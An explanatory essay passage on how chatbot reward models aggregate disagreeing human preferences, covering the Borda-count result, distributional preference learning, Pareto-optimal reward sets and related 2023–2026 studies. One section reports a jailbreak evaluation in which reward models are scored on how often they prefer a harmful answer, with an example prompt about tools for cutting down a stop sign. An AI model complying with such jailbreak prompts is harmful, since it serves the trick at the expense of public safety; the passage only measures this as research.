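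The third source is attitudes to risk. A person who makes the usual choices in Allais's problem could become consistent by playing safe both times or by taking the larger gamble both times. Thoma suspects there is often no psychological fact about which reflects the person's real attitude.

An economist who assigns one precise utility function to such a person has to fill the gaps, and may fill them with the economist's own values. Thoma finds examples in discussions of "nudging", which tend to assume that shoppers really prefer the healthier snack, and in methods that correct risky choices towards risk neutrality. This can lead to needless interference. If a tenant switches between two flats at no cost, and her desires don't favour either, a policy that steers her towards one doesn't serve her interests any better.

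This criticism applies when the only argument for a precise figure is that a rational person would have one, not when someone makes a clear mistake, such as overpaying for electricity.

Thoma sees two ways forward. One is a framework that Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel published in 2009. It ranks one option above another when a person consistently prefers it across contexts, leaving aside clear mistakes such as false beliefs. Suppose one student gives both of the earlier valuations of a mug, $7.12 and $3.12, in different contexts. Under this framework, buying the mug for $2 makes her better off and buying it for $9 makes her worse off, but buying it for $5 can't be ranked against not buying it. If we instead averaged her two values to $5.12, we would conclude that she gains 12 cents by buying it for $5.

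The other option is to keep the precise figures and admit that they rest partly on something besides what people want, such as the value of health. A government that has to set a policy may have no alternative when people's preferences don't determine the answer. Thoma requires that the government make this choice openly and under democratic control.

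## 2023 to 2026: preference distributions learned from human judgments

Most companies that build chatbots reduce what people want to a single number. Annotators read a prompt and two possible answers, and mark the one they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns from these judgments to give every answer a score. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

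*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the reward model is an ordinary logit model of choice, like the one for coffee and tea, with a noise scale of 1 and scores in place of utilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded judgments as likely as possible. A newer method, direct preference optimization, uses no separate reward model, but the survey notes that it still represents a preference as a difference between two scores, so it has the same weakness when people disagree.

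The logit rule would be correct if all annotators had the same utilities and their judgments differed only through random error. In practice, annotators also differ in their values, their needs and how they read the instructions, and the reward model usually gets no information about these differences.

### Scores that count wins

The current debate about these scores began with *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which worked out what a reward model learns from judgments with hidden context. The scores rank answers by Borda count if annotators compare every pair of answers equally often and the data is unlimited. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating an answer picked at random. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century.

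The proof is short. Write r(a) for the score of answer a, and let p(a, c) be the share of judgments that favour a over c, with p(a, a) set to one half. The scores fit best when each answer's expected wins under the logit rule add up to its actual wins:

Σ 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(c)))) = Σ p(a, c)

Both sums run over every answer c. The right side is the number of answers multiplied by the Borda count of a. The left side depends on a only through r(a) and increases with it, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

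The Borda count can rank options differently from mean utility even when most people agree with the mean-utility ranking. Suppose 60% of annotators have the utilities in the first row below, and the other 40% have those in the second.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of annotators | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% of annotators | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean utility | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 60% | 70% | 20% |

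A has the highest mean utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But B gets the highest score, because everybody prefers it to C. The best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. They imply that 42% of annotators prefer A to B, but 60% actually do.

If we remove C, A gets the higher score, so including C can change whether A or B comes first, even though nobody prefers C to B. The larger group could also put A first by pretending to prefer C to B. B's win rate would then fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, while A's would stay at 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives annotators a reason to misreport what they want.

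*AllotNet* (2026), which models people's judgments about sharing out humanitarian aid, adds that the Borda count can rank a dominated option highest. That can't happen here if "dominated" means that everybody prefers some other option, because that other option would win whenever the dominated one did and would also beat it directly. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) builds on a similar result, that a single reward model ranks a pair correctly when people's preferences about that pair are consistent.

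### Double or nothing

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option a below 0.8 is worth a to everyone. Each option a of 0.8 or above is worth 2a to half of people and nothing to the rest. The mean utility of every option therefore equals its number, so option 1 has the highest mean.

An option with number a below 0.8 beats every option with a lower number. It also wins half of its comparisons with the options from 0.8 upwards, which make up a fifth of the total, so its Borda count is a + 0.1. An option from 0.8 upwards beats all the options below 0.8, but only for half of people. Its comparisons with the other double-or-nothing options bring its count to 0.45 + (a − 0.8)/2.

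| Option | Mean utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Option 1 ties with option 0.45, although option 1's mean utility is more than twice as high. The scores fitted in the simulation closely followed the Borda count.

That ranking isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who would rather not leave half of people with nothing might also choose option 0.79. But the Borda count doesn't measure that kind of caution. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it replaces each utility with the share of options in the same context that have a lower utility, then averages these shares. It therefore needs no common unit for comparing people, but it ignores how strongly they prefer one option to another.

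Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each lose 1 unit of utility if an answer mentions the grant, while the other 20% each gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 units, but the answer that leaves it out gets the higher score because four in five annotators prefer it.

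No other analysis of these judgments would solve the problem. If the grant were worth only 2 units to poorer students, mentioning it would be worth −0.4 on average, yet every annotator would make the same choices as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons with hidden context can't always reveal which option has the higher mean utility. Numerical ratings of each answer would help, because a model fitted to them by least squares learns the mean, but we would have to assume that a rating of 8 means the same thing to everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous.

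The Borda count and mean utility rank answers the same way when people's departures from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, except for some unusual distributions. Random mistakes might meet these conditions, but a disagreement that affects some answers much more than others does not.

The theorem also describes an ideal case. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that real reward models are trained on only a small sample of comparisons and must generalise from it, so their scores only approximate the Borda count. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) nevertheless treat the result as part of a general pattern in which a model's training objective acts as a voting rule, even if the designers never meant to choose one.

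### A distribution for every answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which changes the reward model to output a distribution of possible scores for each answer. The distribution is meant to show how the answer's utility varies with the hidden context.

One version gives each answer a normal distribution with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers a to b is

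Φ((μₐ − μ_b)/√(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. This is Thurstone's law of 1927 with the correlation between the two impressions set to zero. The other version, called categorical, gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, and compares independent draws from the two answers' distributions. Both versions learn from the same pairwise judgments as an ordinary reward model.

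The researchers measure the effect of hidden context with

r² = variance of the means/(variance of the means + average variance within answers)

The result is 1 if each answer has a single definite score, and it falls as the scores for individual answers spread out.

They tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on all of the data isn't given the instruction each annotator followed, so the instruction is a hidden context. For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data, and only 0.53 on the combined data. For the categorical version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture without labels for the instructions. The r² values are comparable only within each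 version.

The researchers then tested the reward model on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe answer and one harmful one, and they counted how often the model preferred the harmful one. For ordinary prompts, they also checked how often the model agreed with annotators about which of two answers was more helpful.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
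|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution and then taking its mean did slightly worse than learning a single score. The improvement came entirely from ranking answers by a low quantile of their score distributions. In one example, a prompt asked for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher mean score than a polite refusal because it was more helpful, but its scores were more spread out. The 1% quantile of a normal distribution is about μ − 2.33σ, so the harmful answer can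 rank below the refusal if its spread is wide enough.

This is good evidence that the spread contains useful information about conflicting instructions. But the experiment tested how reward models rank prepared pairs of answers, not how chatbots trained with those models behave.

A low quantile also doesn't always protect a minority. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant has a 1% quantile of −1, because most students lose 1 unit. If leaving it out is worth 0 to everybody, the cautious rule chooses to leave it out. But if we set the zero point for poorer students at knowing about the grant, mentioning it is worth 0 to them and leaving it out is worth −20, so the rule chooses to mention it. The annotators' choices are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine the zero point, as with the traveller's worst-case rule.

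### Who likes which answer

Distributional preference learning gives each answer its own marginal distribution, so it does not record whether the people who like one answer also like another. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) objects that this information matters when a system takes several steps in a row, because the same person is affected by all of them.

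Suppose a robot can take steps A, B and C, and two equally large groups of people value them as follows.

| | A | B | C | A and B | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Each step has the same utility distribution, with an even chance of 10 or 0. A model given only these distributions can't distinguish the two plans, although the first gives everything to one group and the second treats both equally. Treating the steps as independent gives each plan a 25% chance of being worth 20, a 50% chance of 10 and a 25% chance of 0, which is wrong for both.

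Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that this is not a problem when a chatbot gives a single answer, which is like picking one of Gilboa and Schmeidler's urns. But it is a problem when a chatbot offers two drafts and lets the user pick. Offering B and C would please everybody, while offering A and B would please only half.

It can also affect what a model learns about single answers, because the same annotator judges both answers in a pair. In the double-or-nothing simulation, half of people value option 1 at 2 and option 0.9 at 1.8, and the rest value both at 0. If ties count as half a win, option 1 wins 75% of the time. Independent draws from the two correct distributions give only 62.5%. To match the judgments, training has to move the learned distributions away from the correct ones.

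Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues instead learn a set of complete reward functions, each of which scores every option from one point of view. They start with many random candidates and shuffle the recorded judgments. They keep the candidates that agree with the first judgment, then those that also agree with the second, and so on, skipping any judgment that no remaining candidate satisfies. The candidate left at the end joins the next set. They repeat this with new orders, make small random changes to the candidates, and start again. Different orders favour different points of view, so the final set should include a good function for each group.

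The method doesn't require data on which group each annotator belongs to. But we can't always tell from anonymous judgments which opinions go together, as we saw with the drinker who ranked coffee and tea above juice and water. To find the right function for a group, the researchers use a small sample of judgments from that group alone. In the double-or-nothing simulation, a sample 2% as large as the training data was enough to find a suitable function for each group. A rival method, which assumes the logit rule, found a suitable function for only one group.

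In another test, an agent had to cross a grid through one of two doors, and each group of simulated annotators preferred a different door. The new method produced a policy for each group, while a rival method served only one. On the jailbreak test, the new method's reward functions scored the harmful answer higher 17.6% of the time when the researchers averaged the functions' scores, and 15.0% when they used the 10% quantile. The categorical method had reached 13.4% with its 1% quantile. The grid test is more relevant because a jailbreak involves only one answer, for which separate distributions should be enough.

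If some of the context is on record, a model can use it directly. *AllotNet* learns several sets of weights for judging how to distribute aid and combines them based on recorded facts. This avoids averaging the differences away, but it can't account for context that nobody recorded.

### Comparing learned distributions with people's ratings

A learned distribution is useful only if it resembles the spread of people's actual opinions. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Diffusion Reward Models*, using datasets in which several annotators had judged the same answers. In one, annotators rated answers from 0 to 4. For 43% of answers, the highest and lowest helpfulness ratings were at least 2 points apart, and 24% of answers received both low and high ratings. But disagreement depended on the question. In another dataset, annotators agreed completely about harmlessness in 87% of cases.

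A normal curve has one peak, so it can't represent the split in scores when some people love an answer and others hate it. Wang and colleagues built a reward model whose score distributions can have any number of peaks. The model starts with random numbers and uses the prompt and the answer to adjust them in small steps until they become scores. Running this process 32 times from different starting numbers gives a sample of scores.

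For helpfulness, the model's distributions were closer to people's ratings than a single predicted score was. The average distance, meaning how far one distribution must shift to match the other, was 0.80 rating points for the model and 1.03 for the single score. A fixed distribution based on overall ratings, the same for every answer, also scored 1.03. For correctness, the model again did best on distance, but the fixed distribution did slightly better on two other measures.

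The model produced more than one peak for 38% of answers whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most 1 point, 56% of those whose ratings differed by at least 2, and 63% of those with both low and high ratings. Multiple peaks were therefore more common when people disagreed, but they are an unreliable sign of disagreement about any one answer, given the 38% rate when people nearly agreed.

The model averaged 66.2 on benchmarks that test whether a reward model can recognise the better answer. With the same training data and underlying language model, a model with fixed scores averaged 62.3, and one that predicts a set of quantiles averaged 64.1. Since the researchers ranked answers by the mean of the 32 samples, the higher average doesn't show that the spread is useful for ranking. Skywork-Reward-V2, which gives a single score but was trained on different data, averaged 76.9.

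Wang and colleagues tested the spread in two other ways. They let the model decline to judge the 30% of cases in which its distributions left the most doubt about the winner. Its accuracy on the remaining cases rose by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points on one benchmark, and by an average of 2.8 points on another. When the model had to choose every time, they ranked answers by

μ − 0.4σ

instead of by the mean. That helped in every test, but only by 0.06 to 0.38 points. In these tests, the spread was much more useful for recognising doubtful judgments than for choosing a better answer.

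### Planning for drivers' choices

A wrong distribution can lead to poor decisions even when the planner is careful, as Hudson and colleagues show with a simulated ride-sharing service. Their method learns the distribution of drivers' costs from the features of each stretch of road and how often drivers use it. The planner draws many scenarios, each with one set of costs per driver, so it accounts for how a driver's preferences on different routes are related. It then assigns drivers to riders to minimise the average cost in the worst 5% of scenarios.

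Besides the planner that ignored risk, Hudson and colleagues compared their method with four others that learned distributions and planned for the worst 5% in the same way. Their method reduced post-decision surprise by a factor of 1.6 to 25, and performed almost as well as a planner given the true distributions.

With the other methods, drivers arrived early too often, though rarely late. More training data made some of these methods' plans worse. Hudson and colleagues suspect that the methods learned the wrong pattern of variation. In the simulation, roads with high costs also tended to have variable costs, but the methods assigned high cost and high variability to different roads, so too many roads looked risky. Every method used the same cautious rule, so the differences came from how well each had learned the distribution.

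### Disagreements that no single score can fit

A reward model first converts a prompt and answer into a list of numerical features, called a representation, and then calculates a score from them. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, prove that richer representations can expose disagreements that no single score can fit, even though we might expect such representations to make people's judgments easier to fit.

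In their example, two thirds of annotators prefer the first of three answers to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. The drinker whose rankings of coffee, tea and juice changed with the time of day produced the same pattern. No set of scores can fit it exactly, because the score would have to fall by log 2 at each step around the loop and still return to its starting value. A reward model fits the pattern best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair.

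Now suppose a poorer representation encodes the first and third answers identically. The reward model again predicts 50% for every pair, but apparently for a different reason. Averaging over those two answers makes the disagreement look like an even split, which a single score fits perfectly.

Dong and colleagues separate these two kinds of error with a formula. Let p be the true share of annotators who prefer one answer to another, p̃ the share after averaging over answers that look the same to the model, and q the model's prediction. Using the KL divergence from the discussion of active inference, the avoidable error is the average of

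D(p‖p̃) + D(p̃‖q)

The first term measures what the representation loses, and the second measures what a single score can't fit. In the example, the error for each pair of different answers is about 0.057 with either representation. The first term accounts for all of that error with the poorer representation, and the second accounts for all of it with the richer one.

In general, if each new representation keeps all the distinctions of the previous one, the theorem's lower limit on the first term never rises and its lower limit on the second never falls. Richer features need not make the overall fit worse, because a reward model that didn't use the new ones would do as well as before. In tests on simulated data and on people's opinions of jokes and sushi, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. That probably reflects limits on how the researchers fitted the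 scores, as well as the disagreements themselves. In practice, the theorem means that once a representation distinguishes the answers well, improving it further can't remove the error caused by using one score.

### When one score needs fewer judgments

If a single score per answer fits people's preferences, a model that uses one has the advantage of learning about each answer from every comparison in which it appears. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) compares this model with one that learns a separate probability for every pair of answers. The pairwise model can represent loops, but it learns about each pair only from judgments of that pair.

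For a simple calculation, they assume that the true chance of preferring answer i to answer j is

½ + rᵢ − rⱼ

There are K answers, and annotators judge each pair n times. We want a limit on the largest error in any predicted probability that will hold with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With a separate estimate for each of the M = K(K − 1)/2 pairs, the limit is

√(log(2M/δ)/(2n))

With one score per answer, it is

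√(2(K − 1) log(2K/δ)/(nK²))

The error limit for single scores is smaller than the limit for separate estimates by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of K. For 100 answers, 100 judgments of each pair and 95% confidence, the limits are about 4 percentage points for single scores and 25 for separate estimates. Separate estimates would need about 37 times as many judgments to guarantee the same accuracy. Accuracy matters because a chatbot trained to get high scores tends to find the answers that the model overrates.

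The argument holds only when a single score per answer can represent the annotators' preferences. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the model predicts that 42% of annotators prefer A to B when the true figure is 60%, and collecting more judgments in the same way would never correct this error. The comparison is also between guaranteed limits on error, and typical errors may be much smaller.

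It also doesn't count strongly against distributional preference learning. For 100 answers, a model that estimates every pair separately has to estimate 4,950 numbers, while a model with a mean and a variance for each answer has to estimate about 200. The second model can also learn about an answer from all of that answer's comparisons, so it should need much less extra data, although Formenti and colleagues don't calculate how much.

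Spread in the predictions can also come from scarce data rather than from disagreement between people. Formenti and colleagues trained five models on separate parts of a dataset and measured how much their predictions differed. A language model supplied the correct labels in place of people. On new comparisons, the average of the five predictions was right 92% of the time in the tenth of cases where the models differed least, and 59% in the tenth where they differed most. More judgments should reduce this spread. If the spread comes from hidden context, more judgments of the same kind will only measure it more precisely, so the developer has to find out what the annotators were thinking of when they disagreed.
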